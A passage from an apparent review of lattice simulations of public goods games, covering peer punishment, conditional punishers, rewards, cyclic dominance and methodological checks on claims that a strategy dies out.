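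Szolnoki and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a grid divided into large rectangular blocks, each filled with one, two or three of the strategies. At first, players cannot copy anyone across a block's border, which gives each block time to develop its own pattern. The researchers then lift the restriction and watch which way the borders move. The pattern that invades all the others is the one to expect on a very large grid.

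A larger lattice cannot always replace this test. With r = 3.5, a fee of 0.4 and fines between about 0.61 and 0.66, cooperators nearly always died out from random starts, even on lattices with a side above 5,000, and defectors and pool punishers remained, apparently permanently. Yet a 10 by 10 block of cooperators was enough to invade them, and after a long transition all three strategies coexisted.

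Perc and colleagues suggest that the first studies of punishment on networks could have benefited from such tests, which might reveal additional stable states. The extinctions reported in those studies are therefore less certain than they appear.

### When two strategies earn the same

Once the defectors have died out, peer punishers and unconditional cooperators earn the same payoff, so payoffs no longer influence who copies whom. The grid then behaves like the *voter model*, in which each site adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, and a run can become extremely long.

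In the voter model, an opinion can spread into a region of the other opinion only at the region's boundary, as *Percolation and coarsening in the bidimensional voter model* (2015) explains. In many physical systems, surface tension smooths these boundaries and makes small patches shrink. *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension* (2001) shows that the voter model has no surface tension, so its patches grow only because their ragged borders move at random.

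The typical patch widens roughly with the square root of time, according to *Coarsening phenomena* (2014), so becoming four times as wide takes about sixteen times as long. A larger lattice protects against accidental extinction, but researchers must run the simulation for longer.

After defectors disappear from a finite lattice, either punishers or cooperators eventually take over, each with a probability equal to their share of the lattice when the defectors disappeared. A run that stops early will show the two strategies coexisting, while a longer one will show one of them dying out. Neither result is evidence that one strategy does better than the other in the absence of defectors.

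In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) broke the tie between cooperators and punishers by letting players occasionally switch to a random strategy. At one switch per million updates, a lattice of side 1,600 has two or three switches per Monte Carlo step. Some of these create defectors, who spread among cooperators but not among punishers, so the punishers soon win. Mutation this rare hardly changed which strategies survived in this model, but it made runs much shorter. At about one switch per hundred updates, however, defectors took over almost the whole lattice, so researchers cannot keep raising the mutation rate until a run finishes.

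### What the simulated players have in common

Even a carefully tested phase diagram describes only one kind of player. In nearly all lattice studies of reward and punishment, players copy neighbours who earn more, which assumes that they know what their neighbours earn. They follow the same strategy in all five of their groups, whatever the other members do. Punishers recognise every defector and never fine a contributor by mistake.

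Relaxing these assumptions can change who survives. Perc and colleagues describe a model with conditional cooperators, who contribute only if enough others in the group do. These players won even at very low r because they stopped contributing wherever they faced defectors, which left the defectors nothing to exploit.

The assumption that players imitate one another has attracted the most criticism. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite experimental evidence that imitation can account for about 62% of people's strategic choices. They also cite experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what others earned.

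Some researchers have therefore replaced imitation with *reinforcement learning*, in which players learn by trial and error from their own payoffs. In *Q-learning*, a common version, each player keeps a score for every action in every situation, such as contributing when most neighbours defect. She usually picks the action with the higher score, then adjusts that score using what she earned and what she can expect to earn next.

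*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared imitation with Q-learning on a square lattice without incentives. Imitating cooperators needed r above 4.59 to survive, or 4.80 when all players updated at once. Q-learners, who also updated at once, needed only 3.29. The set-up differs from the one that gave 3.74, so these thresholds can be compared only with each other. The cooperators among the Q-learners were scattered evenly over the grid instead of forming clusters, so ordinary network reciprocity cannot explain why they survived. When Q-learners could also stay out of the game, the waves of cyclic dominance known from imitation models did not appear. This matters because cyclic dominance kept both cooperators and defectors alive in the pool-punishment example.

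Other learning rules give different results. In *LMFPPO-UBP*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained players with a deep-learning method on a 200 × 200 lattice. Without fines, cooperation appeared only at about r = 5, where a contributor gets back what they put in, so the lattice apparently did not help cooperators. An outside fine of 0.5 for each cooperating neighbour lowered the threshold to about 4.3.

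The update rule can reverse a network's effect on cooperation. In imitation models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, hubs (players with very many neighbours) typically cooperate and sustain cooperation around them. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* that hubs using Q-learning hardly ever cooperated, while players with few neighbours cooperated more often.

*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) comb ​ines Q-learning with punishment in the same game and reports a discontinuous transition. In its model, cooperators punish defectors with some probability. None of these studies of learning lets unconditional cooperators compete with enforcers, so they do not show whether second-order free-riders would survive among players who learn this way.

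### Before trusting a claim that a strategy "dies out"

- Compare r with the thresholds for the same set-up without incentives (3.74 and 5.49 on the standard lattice).
- Check the size of the lattice and whether a larger one gave the same survivors. With three or more strategies, a side of a few hundred may be too small.
- Look for a test in which the researchers put a block of the lost strategy back or let prepared end states invade one another.
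- Find out whether the shares had stopped changing when the run ended, and whether the last strategies to compete earned different payoffs. If they earned the same, chance decided the winner.
- See whether the researchers tried mutation or another update rule. If they didn't, the claim holds only for players who copy their neighbours and never try anything new.

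## Lattice simulations of peer punishment

In a well-mixed population, peer punishers decline relative to unconditional cooperators as long as there are defectors to punish. On a lattice, punishers can instead survive while unconditional cooperators die out. Two papers from 2010 established this, and most later work on spatial punishment builds on them.

### Four strategies and a scale for the fines

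Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, filled a square lattice with equal numbers of four strategies. Three are familiar: the unconditional cooperator, the defector and the peer punisher, whom they call a "moralist". The fourth is a defector who punishes other defectors, or "immoralist". The five overlapping groups and the Fermi rule with K = 0.5 are the standard ones. In each group of five, the payoffs are:

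- unconditional cooperator: r × contributors/5 − 1
- defector: r × contributors/5 − β × (punishing co-players)/4
- punisher: the cooperator's payoff − γ × (defecting co-players)/4
- punishing defector: the defector's payoff − γ × (defecting co-players)/4

Both kinds of punisher count as punishing co-players, and both kinds of defector pay fines. The *full fine*, β, is what a defector pays when all four co-players punish, and the *full cost*, γ, is what a punisher pays when all four co-players defect. A single fine takes β/4 from the defector and costs the punisher γ/4. On this scale, the earlier example of 0.6 per fine at a cost of 0.2 has a full fine of 2.4 and a full cost of 0.8. Some later studies leave out the division by four, so they give smaller numbers for the same fine and cost.

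The researchers mapped which strategies survived at r = 2.0, 3.5 and 4.4 on lattices with sides from 200 to 1,200. Some runs near a phase boundary took 10 million steps to settle.

### One run at r = 4.4

In the run that Helbing and colleagues describe in most detail, r is 4.4, the full fine and full cost are each 0.1, and the lattice has side 100. At this r, unconditional cooperators and defectors coexist if nobody punishes.

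- After 10 steps, defectors are the most common strategy. The random start has scattered contributors among them, so nearly every defector has somebody to exploit.
- After 100 steps, unconditional cooperators are the most common. The contributors who survived the first steps sit in clusters and earn well there. The punishing defectors have almost disappeared.
- After 500 steps, cooperators and punishers occupy separate clusters with defectors in between.
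- After 1,000 steps, defectors are fighting cooperators along some borders and punishers along others.
- After 2,000 steps, the unconditional cooperators are gone. Punishers hold most of the lattice, and a small fraction of defectors survives among them.

The separation into clusters happens by chance. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, explain that the first islands of contributors often contain both cooperators and punishers. Inside an island there are no defectors to punish, so the two strategies earn the same and players copy each other at random. Random copying takes a very long time to make a large area uniform, but these islands are small, so most soon contain only one strategy.

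After that, cooperators and punishers rarely meet. Each cluster gains or loses ground against the defectors around it, and punishers do slightly better than cooperators. Defectors gradually replace the cooperators, and punishers then replace the defectors. Helbing and colleagues call this an *indirect territorial battle*.

### Why punishers do better at the border

With the fine and the cost both at 0.1, punishing gives no advantage over plain cooperation on a straight border. A punisher at the border meets defectors seven times across its five groups, and the defector facing it meets punishers seven times. Both lose 7 × 0.025 = 0.175, so the gap between them is 4.68, the same as a cooperator would have over a defector.

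The advantage arises when defectors get inside a cluster. A lone defector surrounded by punishers faces four of them in each of its five groups, so it pays 20 fines, or 0.5 in total. The cost of imposing those fines is spread over twelve punishers, and each immediate neighbour pays for only two, or 0.05. The defector still earns more than these neighbours, but by 1.91 rather than the 2.36 it would have among cooperators. Under the Fermi rule, it therefore copies a contributing neighbour about 2.1% of the time rather than 0.9%. The difference is small, but it applies to every such defector at every step.

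The imbalance is just as large in the other direction when a lone punisher is among defectors, because she pays for 20 fines while each defector next to her pays two. Punishment is thus much better for holding territory than for entering it, and a punisher needs other punishers around her.

This also explains why the well-mixed result does not apply on a lattice. In a well-mixed population, cooperators and punishers face the same defectors, so any fine that holds defectors back helps both equally, but only punishers bear the cost of imposing it. On a lattice, fines mostly protect the cluster of punishers that imposes them. Cooperators in a different cluster avoid that cost, but no one punishes the defectors on their border.

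However, when Helbing and colleagues raised the cost of punishing to 0.3, keeping r at 4.4 and the fine at 0.1, the punishers died out, leaving cooperators and defectors. At that cost, a punisher on a straight border earns only 4.33 more than the defector facing her, while a cooperator in the same position earns 4.68 more.

### The phase diagrams

The second 2010 paper removed the punishing defectors, leaving cooperators, defectors and punishers, and used r = 3.8, just above the 3.74 that cooperators need to survive without help. Together, the two papers give the following survivors as the fine increases:

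| r | Small fines | Intermediate fines | Large fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Defectors | (no such phase) | Punishers |
| 3.5 | Defectors | Defectors and punishers, if the cost is below 0.51 | Punishers |
| 3.8 | Cooperators and defectors | Defectors and punishers, if the cost is below about 0.65 | Punishers |
| 4.4 | Cooperators and defectors | Defectors and punishers, at moderate costs | Punishers |

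Punishers need a lower ratio of fine to cost when r is higher. At r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.1, the last defectors disappear at a fine of 0.326.

At r = 3.8, unconditional cooperators share the lattice with defectors until the fine reaches a threshold, just above which punishers abruptly replace the cooperators. An indirect battle would produce this jump, because even a tiny advantage against defectors lets the better of the two contributing strategies displace the other completely if the run is long enough.

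When Helbing and colleagues varied the neighbourhoods, punishers could still displace unconditional cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. A random network on which every player has four neighbours gave similar results to the lattice. The researchers expect the effect to disappear in very large groups, where everyone interacts with everyone else, as in a well-mixed population.

### When the defectors go first

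Some defectors survived in the run at r = 4.4, and their presence caused the unconditional cooperators to die out. At larger fines, punishers eliminate the defectors while unconditional cooperators still hold part of the lattice. The two remaining strategies then earn the same, and sites switch between them at random, as in the voter model.

Helbing and colleagues simulated this case on 400 × 400 lattices for up to 10 million steps. They report that punishers win because they are in the majority by the time the defectors disappear. But punishers who hold 60% of the lattice at that point still lose about 40% of runs.

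Rare mutation removes the uncertainty by bringing defectors back. In their follow-up on mutation, Helbing and colleagues started with this mixture of 60% punishers and 40% unconditional cooperators. Without mutation, the shares had hardly changed after 10,000 steps. With mutation, new defectors multiplied among the cooperators, and punishers then spread into the areas the defectors had taken. The share of defectors rose temporarily just before the punishers won, then fell once few cooperators were left to exploit.

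Punishers therefore need defectors to get rid of unconditional cooperators, whom they never beat directly. Where a punisher and a cooperator meet near a defector, the cooperator earns more because it doesn't pay the cost of fining. If there is no defector nearby, the two earn the same.

The same tie causes drift in well-mixed populations. In *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010), genes set each player's probabilities of cooperating and of punishing. The gene for punishing began to drift once punishment that was effective and took little from the punisher's payoff had nearly eliminated defectors.

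This affects how to read the last column of the table. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, label such regions "punishers only" on the grounds that even an arbitrarily small mutation rate would produce that result. The label is fair if new defectors occasionally appear, as they presumably do in any real population. In a closed population, unconditional cooperators can survive in these regions for an extremely long time and sometimes win.

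### Where unconditional cooperators survive punishment

Szolnoki and colleagues also extended the search to much more expensive punishment, and found unconditional cooperators surviving at r = 2.0, where neither 2010 paper had found any. Their model includes pool punishers, but these died out in all the runs described here. It does not divide the fine and cost by four, so the following amounts are per fine. With each fine costing the punisher 0.8, the survivors were:

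| Each fine | Survivors |
|---|---|
| Below 1.00 | Defectors, who push punishers back directly |
| 1.00 to 1.48 | Usually defectors, who win only because cooperators weaken the punishers |
| 1.48 to 2.10 | Cooperators, defectors and punishers |
| Above 2.10 | Punishers |

Payoffs along a straight border between punishers and defectors show how unconditional cooperators get in between them. At a fine of 1.8, which is in the range where all three strategies survive, a punisher on the border bears the cost of imposing seven fines and ends up with −3.4. The defector opposite pays seven fines and ends up with −9.8, so punishers should advance. But an unconditional cooperator in the punisher's place would earn 2.2. Unconditional cooperation therefore spreads along the border, and the snapshots show cooperators forming a layer one player thick between the punishers and the defectors.

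A single layer of cooperators between punishers and defectors is fairly safe. Each defector still shares one group with the punishers, so it pays one fine and earns 1.0, less than the cooperator's 2.2. If the layer becomes two players thick, the punishers are too far away to fine the defectors, who then earn 2.8 and start to invade. Defectors break through in some places and punishers advance in others, and the two movements balance when the fine is between 1.48 and 2.10.

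With fines between 1.00 and 1.48, the cooperators spread along the whole border and the balance breaks down. Defectors then eliminate the punishers with the cooperators' help, and afterward eliminate the cooperators too. On larger lattices, a colony of punishers sometimes outlives the cooperators and goes on to win. Szolnoki and colleagues note that a single cooperator placed on the colony's border would reverse this outcome.

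Second-order free-riding is therefore a threat on a lattice too, but only when punishment is very costly. At r = 2.0, defectors and cooperators cause this problem at high fines only if each fine costs the punisher more than 0.59. Below that cost, a sufficiently high fine removes the defectors and leaves cooperators and punishers tied. A contribution to one group's pot costs 1, so above this threshold a punisher spends more than half a contribution on every defector she fines. On the scale of the 2010 papers, the threshold is a full cost of about 2.4, far above the values at which those papers found their most interesting phases.

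### How far space solves second-order free-riding

Helbing and colleagues wrote that in space the second-order free-rider problem is "naturally resolved". How well this holds up depends on r.

At r = 3.8 and 4.4, unconditional cooperators could survive without any punishment, so if they disappear, it is because punishers outcompeted them. This happens when the fine is large enough relative to its cost. At r = 4.4 and a full fine of 0.1, punishers displaced cooperators when the cost was 0.1 but lost to them when it was 0.3. The claim is strongest at these values of r, although punishers have to be reasonably efficient. When fines are large enough to eliminate the defectors early, the claim also relies on mutation.

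At r = 3.5, Helbing and colleagues found no phase in which unconditional cooperators survived. Cooperators would also have died out at this r without punishers, so their absence doesn't show that punishers beat them. The punishers' survival is more surprising. They can survive because defectors quickly eliminate the cooperators, who would otherwise exploit the punishers.

At r = 2.0, the claim holds when punishing only slightly reduces the punisher's payoff. It fails in some cases where the reduction is large, and there cooperators either survive alongside punishers and defectors or cause the punishers to die out. Above r = 5.49, defectors die out even without punishment, and whether punishers or cooperators remain in the end depends only on chance.

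### Defectors who punish defectors

The punishing defectors in the four-strategy model resemble Heckathorn's hypocrites, who shirk but press others to contribute. They seem bound to fail because they pay to punish others and are also fined themselves. In the same surroundings, a punishing defector never earns more than an ordinary one.

Punishing defectors died out quickly in nearly all the four-strategy runs. The exception was a small region at r = 3.5 where punishing costs almost nothing. In one run there, with a full fine of 0.12 and a full cost of 0.005, the unconditional cooperators had died out after 250 steps and ordinary defectors were the most common strategy. Punishers and punishing defectors then spread together, and after 12,000 steps they were the only two strategies left.

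In this region, punishers and punishing defectors depend on each other. The punishing defectors benefit from the punishers' contributions, and the punishers benefit from the extra fines on ordinary defectors. The partnership is fragile, and in the follow-up on mutation, Helbing and colleagues report 0.013 as the highest full cost at which it exists when r = 3.5. A larger fine also ends it, because punishing defectors are fined too.

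The second 2010 paper simulated defectors who punish, but no cooperators who punish, again at r = 3.8. Unconditional cooperators were then the only contributors, and they survived at every fine and cost. With a full cost below 0.095 and a moderate fine, their alliance with the punishing defectors eliminated the ordinary defectors. The alliance needed both the cooperators' contributions and the punishing defectors' fines. Neither group could take over the ordinary defectors' territory alone, so the two expanded in a nearly constant ratio.

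Here, raising the fine eventually lowered cooperation. At a cost of 0.01, ordinary defectors returned once the fine exceeded 2.17, because the punishing defectors declined as they fined one another. Above 3.88 no punishing defectors were left, and the lattice looked as it would without punishment. The paper's title comes from this result. When the punishers contributed, a larger fine never lowered cooperation.

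At r = 3.8, the cooperators would have survived alongside defectors anyway, so the alliance only increased their numbers. Helbing and colleagues report similar diagrams at smaller r, where defectors take over if fines are small. In that range, unconditional cooperators survive because of fines that other players pay to impose. But this result depends on leaving out punishers who contribute. With all four strategies present at r = 3.5, the cooperators died out.

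### Punishing only when defectors advance

The punishers described so far fine every defector they meet by the same amount. Several later studies let punishers vary their punishment, which can lower the cost of enforcement and so might change how they fare against unconditional cooperators.

*Self-organization of punishment in structured populations* (Perc and Szolnoki, 2012) does not treat punishers as a separate strategy. The lattice starts with only cooperators and defectors. Whenever a defector converts a cooperator, the remaining cooperators in the groups that contain the converted player raise their fines by one step, and their costs rise in proportion. If defectors stop spreading, the fines fall one step at a time.

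With this rule, only cooperators near a contested border punish at any time. Their short bursts of heavy fines straighten the border, which favours cooperators. In a comparison at r = 2.8, with the fine equal to the cost, adaptive and permanent punishers started from the same ragged border. The adaptive rule led to full cooperation, while the permanent punishers lost to the defectors, even though the researchers had helped them by leaving out unconditional cooperators.

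Punishment helps cooperators less as its cost rises relative to the fine. When the cost was half the fine, a large enough step produced full cooperation even at r = 1. When the cost equaled the fine, cooperation failed below r = 2.48 however large the step. When the cost was twice the fine, cooperators still needed r above 3.74 to survive, as they do without punishment, but the threshold for eliminating defectors fell from r = 5.49 to 3.99.

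Once the defectors have gone, the fines fall to zero and every player behaves like an unconditional cooperator. But these players are only temporarily second-order free-riders, because each would start punishing again if a neighbour became a defector. Their survival therefore isn't evidence that unconditional cooperators can survive.

### Punishing in proportion to support

In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2013) kept fixed strategies and added the *conditional punisher*, who fines defectors in proportion to the number of punishers in the group, including herself. A lone conditional punisher imposes a quarter of the usual fine and bears a quarter of the usual cost. With four punishers and one defector, she punishes as hard as an ordinary punisher. Conditional punishers compete with ordinary punishers, unconditional cooperators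 and defectors on lattices with sides from 400 to 3,200.

This reduces the largest cost in the earlier border calculation. A lone conditional punisher among defectors pays for 20 fines at a quarter of the price, so she loses much less by entering their territory.

At r = 3.8, conditional punishers displaced unconditional cooperators at smaller fines than ordinary punishers had needed in the 2010 model. With a full cost of 0.3, raising the fine produced four phases in turn: cooperators and defectors, defectors and conditional punishers, defectors and ordinary punishers, and finally ordinary punishers alone. Unconditional cooperators disappeared at the first transition, after which the two kinds of punisher competed with each other. The competition was again indirect, and the transitions between phases were again sudden.

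At r = 3.5, the cooperators always died out. Ordinary punishers did better than conditional punishers when the cost of punishment was low, and worse when it was high. With a full fine of 0.58 and a full cost of 0.9, a block of ordinary punishers shrank and disappeared. Defectors entered narrow gaps in a block of conditional punishers, but the block kept growing. When defectors in a gap start to spread, they reduce the contributions they depend on, so their payoffs fall and neighbours stop copying them. Some defectors survived in the gaps in this run, but conditional punishers could eliminate them with larger fines. Conditional punishers also achieved more cooperation for each unit they spent, except when the cost of punishment was very low.

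Small lattices can give misleading results near one of the jumps. Ordinary punishers needed more than a million steps to win there on a lattice of side 1,600, and on a smaller one they could easily die out by chance.

### Punishing harder where most people cooperate

*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) studies a *norm-responsive punisher*, who doubles both the fine she imposes and the cost she bears in any group where at least half of the members contribute. She applies this rule separately in each of her five groups. The paper also tests the reverse rule, with doubling only where fewer than half contribute. In both versions she competes with ordinary punishers, unconditional cooperators and defectors. The noise, K = 0.1, is lower than in the earlier studies. In the runs with mutation, one update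 in a million is a random switch of strategy.

At r = 2.5, with each fine costing the punisher 0.4, defectors no longer dominated once the basic fine reached about 0.46 under the first rule and 0.54 under the reverse rule. (These per-fine amounts are equivalent to full fines of 1.84 and 2.16.) Doubling the fine in mostly cooperative groups works better because defectors there are already outnumbered and the punisher has few fines to impose.

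This 15% difference is between two rules for when to double the fine, although the paper describes it as a saving over uniform punishment. The paper had no run with ordinary punishers alone. Under the reverse rule, ordinary punishers eliminated most of the defectors, so their threshold without the rule may be close to 0.54. The difference also depended on the starting arrangement, since starting from solid blocks lowered the reverse rule's threshold to 0.51.

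Unconditional cooperators didn't disappear in these runs. In one run with r = 2.5 and a fine of 0.5, which started from stripes of the four strategies, 7.5% of the players ended as unconditional cooperators and the rest as the two kinds of punisher. No defectors remained, so all three surviving strategies earned the same. The 7.5% is the share left when the defectors died out, and doesn't show that cooperators can survive against punishers. Mutation should reduce that share further, but on a lattice of side 200, a rate of one in a million produces a mutation only about once every 25 steps.

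At r = 4.0, with a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9, unconditional cooperators made up about half the population and defectors nearly all the rest. This time the cooperators had beaten the punishers, who made up at most a few percent. One would expect this outcome, since a punisher loses nearly twice as much as the fine takes from a defector, and cooperators can survive at this r without any fines.

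### Punishing the neighbours of one's neighbours

In all these models, a punisher's fines protect her own border, which gives her an advantage over cooperators elsewhere. *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2025) examines a form of punishment that weakens this connection. Players fine defectors among their neighbours' neighbours, up to sixteen players each, and leave their own neighbours alone. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs with their eight nearest neighbours, so the numbers don't carry over to the public goods game.

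The researchers compared this indirect punishment with direct punishment in separate simulations, each with both punishing and non-punishing cooperators and defectors. In the harsher of their two settings, a player earns 0.2 more by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating, and cooperation disappears if nobody punishes.

With a fine of 0.2, indirect punishment produced full cooperation when each fine cost the punisher less than 0.02, and more cooperation than direct punishment when it cost less than 0.04. This is because a defector has more possible punishers and may have to pay many more fines, while each punisher loses little at these costs. But cooperation collapsed above a cost of 0.10 under indirect punishment, compared with 0.15 under direct punishment.

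At a punishment cost of 0.03, direct punishers established themselves once the fine exceeded 0.12, and they eliminated defection at 0.26. Indirect punishers established themselves at 0.10, but as the fine rose further, unconditional cooperators gradually replaced them, and cooperation then broke down. It returned only when the fine exceeded 0.58, and defection didn't disappear until 0.66.

A likely reason is that indirect punishment lets cooperators free-ride across the border between clusters. When a cooperator faces a defector, punishers behind the cooperator can fine that defector while the cooperator pays nothing. The defectors next to those punishers go unpunished unless another player fines them. Under direct punishment, a cluster of cooperators has to face its defectors without help, which is how it loses territory. When fines protect others as much as the punishers who pay for them,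 a lattice gives punishers much less of an advantage over unconditional cooperators.

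## Lattice simulations of rewards paid by cooperators

On a lattice, a fine mostly protects the cluster of punishers that pays for it, which gives punishers an advantage over unconditional cooperators. Rewards protect less selectively because rewarders pay every contributor in their groups, including those who reward nobody. An unconditional cooperator with rewarders for neighbours therefore receives an income without helping to fund it. As one would expect, unconditional cooperators usually do better under rewards than under fines in the simulations, and defectors often survive with them.

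### Five outcomes as the reward grows

Szolnoki and Perc filled the standard square lattice with equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, defectors and rewarders. In each group of five, the payoffs are:

- unconditional cooperator: r × contributors/5 − 1 + β × (rewarding co-players)/4
- defector: r × contributors/5
- rewarder: the cooperator's payoff − γ × (contributing co-players)/4

The *full reward*, β, is what a contributor receives when all four co-players are rewarders. The *full cost*, γ, is what a rewarder pays when all four co-players contribute. A single reward is therefore worth β/4 and costs γ/4, the same scale as in the 2010 papers on peer punishment. The two amounts can differ, and Szolnoki and Perc give the example of praise, which takes almost no effort to give but can mean a great deal to the recipient. Defectors neither give nor receive rewards here, although in some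 later models they reward one another.

At r = 2.0, everyone ends up defecting if nobody pays rewards. With the full cost fixed at 0.01, the survivors change as follows when the full reward rises from zero:

1. defectors alone
2. defectors and rewarders, in a very narrow range
3. rewarders alone
4. all three strategies, once the reward passes about 0.775
5. unconditional cooperators and rewarders, above about 0.873

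At the fourth stage, defectors return to the lattice after dying out at a smaller reward. Unconditional cooperators, which died out at every smaller reward, also survive here. Szolnoki and Perc say that moderate rewards may promote cooperation better than high ones. That is true of the total number of contributors at rewards between 0.775 and 0.873, but unconditional cooperators survive only at high rewards.

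### What each player earns among rewarders

The payoffs at r = 2.0, with a full reward of 0.9 and a full cost of 0.05, show what happens at the fourth stage. Defectors survive at this cost but would die out at the same reward if the cost were 0.01. Each reward gives the recipient 0.225 and costs the giver 0.0125.

In a group otherwise made up of rewarders, an unconditional cooperator earns 2 × 5/5 − 1 + 0.9 = 1.90. A rewarder in her place earns 1.85, because she also pays out 0.05. A defector in the same place earns 2 × 4/5 = 1.60. If defectors take the place of some of the rewarders, the payoffs change as follows:

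| Rewarders among the four co-players | Unconditional cooperator | Rewarder | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.00 |

A rewarder earns more than a defector only if at least three of her four co-players are also rewarders. At this r, a contributor gets back 0.6 less than she contributes, and it takes three rewards to make up the difference. Rewarders therefore lose to defectors when scattered but can win in a solid block.

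The unconditional cooperator needs the same three rewarders but pays for none of the rewards. In the first row, she earns more than anyone else. If her four co-players were also unconditional cooperators, she would earn only 1.00, while a defector in her place would still earn 1.60.

These payoffs also depend on a reward being worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. In a cluster, each rewarder gives her fellow rewarders as many rewards as she receives from them, so she gains only the difference between β and γ. If a reward cost as much as it was worth, as in a transfer of money, exchanging rewards would give rewarders no advantage over defectors. In this example, a reward is worth 18 times its cost.

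### How the three strategies replace one another

Szolnoki and Perc demonstrated the process with these values on a 100 × 100 lattice that started from solid areas of each strategy. They followed the borders between the areas for 600 steps.

Defectors invaded the area of unconditional cooperators. On a straight border, the cooperator earns 2.2 and the defector earns 2.8, the same as without rewarders.

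Rewarders invaded the defectors. A rewarder on a straight border receives 13 rewards and pays for 13, so she earns 4.96, while the defector earns 2.8.

Unconditional cooperators spread among the rewarders. A lone cooperator surrounded by rewarders earns 9.5. Each rewarder next to her earns 8.8, because he pays for rewards and gets none from her in the two groups they share. He is therefore more likely to copy her than she is to copy him.

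This last step works differently from the other two. On a straight border between rewarders and cooperators, a rewarder earns 7.68 and the cooperator facing him earns only 6.58, since most of her co-players reward nobody. But a single cooperator one site into the rewarders' half earns 7.93, while the rewarders on either side of her along the border earn 7.23. So unconditional cooperators probably gain ground in small patches and along ragged edges, where each still has many rewarders nearby, rather than as a solid front.

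Cooperators are at risk when such a patch reaches the defectors. Suppose a layer of cooperators one player thick separates the rewarders from the defectors. Each cooperator receives seven rewards and earns 3.78, more than the 2.8 earned by the defector facing her. If the layer becomes two players thick, the cooperators on the outside receive one reward each and earn 2.43, and defectors start to invade. Once the defectors have replaced the cooperators, they face the rewarders directly and lose to them. Cooperators can then spread into the territory the rewarders have gained.

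The same thing happened with very costly peer punishment at r = 2.0, where cooperators were safe in one layer but not in two. In both cases, unconditional cooperators rely on nearby enforcers for protection and lose it when they replace those enforcers.

### Cyclic dominance and how it sets the shares

Defectors, cooperators and rewarders replace one another in a cycle, the same cyclic dominance seen with pool punishment. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews examples from biology, including the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards and strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Biology determines which type beats which in those examples. In the reward model, the cycle arises from the payoffs rather than being built in, and it appears only for some values of r, β and γ.

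The simplest mathematical version of such a circle has a curious property. Suppose that, whenever two strategies meet, one replaces the other at a fixed rate:

- defectors replace cooperators at rate d
- cooperators replace rewarders at rate c
- rewarders replace defectors at rate w

In a well-mixed population, the shares at which the three strategies balance are

defectors : cooperators : rewarders = c : w : d

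Each strategy replaces one of the other two, and its share depends on how fast that one replaces the third. If defectors invade at rate d = 2, cooperators at c = 1 and rewarders at w = 1.5, defectors invade fastest but have the smallest share, 22%, against 33% for cooperators and 44% for rewarders. Doubling c, so that cooperators replace rewarders faster, would lower the cooperators' share to 27% and raise the defectors' to 36%.

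These shares are only a guide to the lattice, where the rates depend on the shapes of the patches. But they explain why Szolnoki and Perc found that, at r = 2.0, the return of defectors was steeper when rewarding cost more. Defectors neither pay nor receive rewards, so the cost doesn't affect them directly. But a higher cost puts rewarders at a greater disadvantage against unconditional cooperators, who then spread and give defectors more cooperators to exploit. Szolnoki and Perc compare this to predators and prey, where helping the prey can end up benefiting the predator.

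In a finite well-mixed population, chance fluctuations eliminate two of the three strategies even when they beat one another in a circle. This takes a time roughly proportional to the population's size. Szolnoki and colleagues explain that a lattice prevents this because a strategy does not meet the strategy that beats it everywhere at once. Defectors may be replacing cooperators in one place while rewarders replace defectors in another. On a large lattice these local changes average out, and each strategy's overall share stays nearly constant.

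On a small lattice, a strategy can die out by chance. If the rewarders die out, defectors replace the cooperators and take over, and if the cooperators die out, rewarders replace the defectors. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review of this line of research, therefore calls such phases "rather precarious" and stresses the need for large systems. Szolnoki and Perc used lattices with sides from 400 to 5,000 for their phase diagrams and let some runs settle for up to 10 million steps.

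Long-distance links may also prevent the strategies from coexisting. In plain rock-paper-scissors models, adding enough random shortcuts to a lattice makes the shares of the three strategies oscillate in sync across the whole network, and the swings can become so large that only one strategy is left. Szolnoki and Perc state that their results hold for reasonable changes in network structure and group size, but their diagrams cover only the square lattice.

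### Why a larger reward can bring defectors back

Defectors return at a reward of 0.775 because unconditional cooperators can survive among the rewarders above that value, and defectors can survive by exploiting the cooperators. At lower rewards, rewarders eliminate both other strategies.

The reason cooperators need such a large reward is less obvious, since rewarders receive it too. One clue is that a lone cooperator among rewarders earns β/2 + 5γ more than each neighbouring rewarder, who receives two fewer rewards and pays the full cost in all five of his groups. Her position resembles that of a lone defector among cooperators at r = 5.5 in a game without incentives. That defector earns 22 while his neighbours earn 20.3, and defectors disappear at that r only because players sometimes copy someone who earns less.

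A larger reward makes this error rarer. With a cost of 0.01 and a reward of 0.4, the cooperator's lead is 0.25, and she copies a rewarder 38% of the time when she compares payoffs with one. At a reward of 0.775, her lead is 0.44 and she copies the rewarder 29% of the time. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the rewarders' advantage on a straight border also grows with the reward. Simulations were needed to locate the threshold.

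Defectors disappear again above a second, higher reward threshold, which rises steeply with the cost of rewarding. Above it, rewarders bordering defectors out-earn them by more and retake ground faster, presumably before the defectors can reach another patch of cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc later reported that at r = 2.0 a high reward removes defectors only if it costs the giver less than 5% of its value.

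### Intermediate and high synergy

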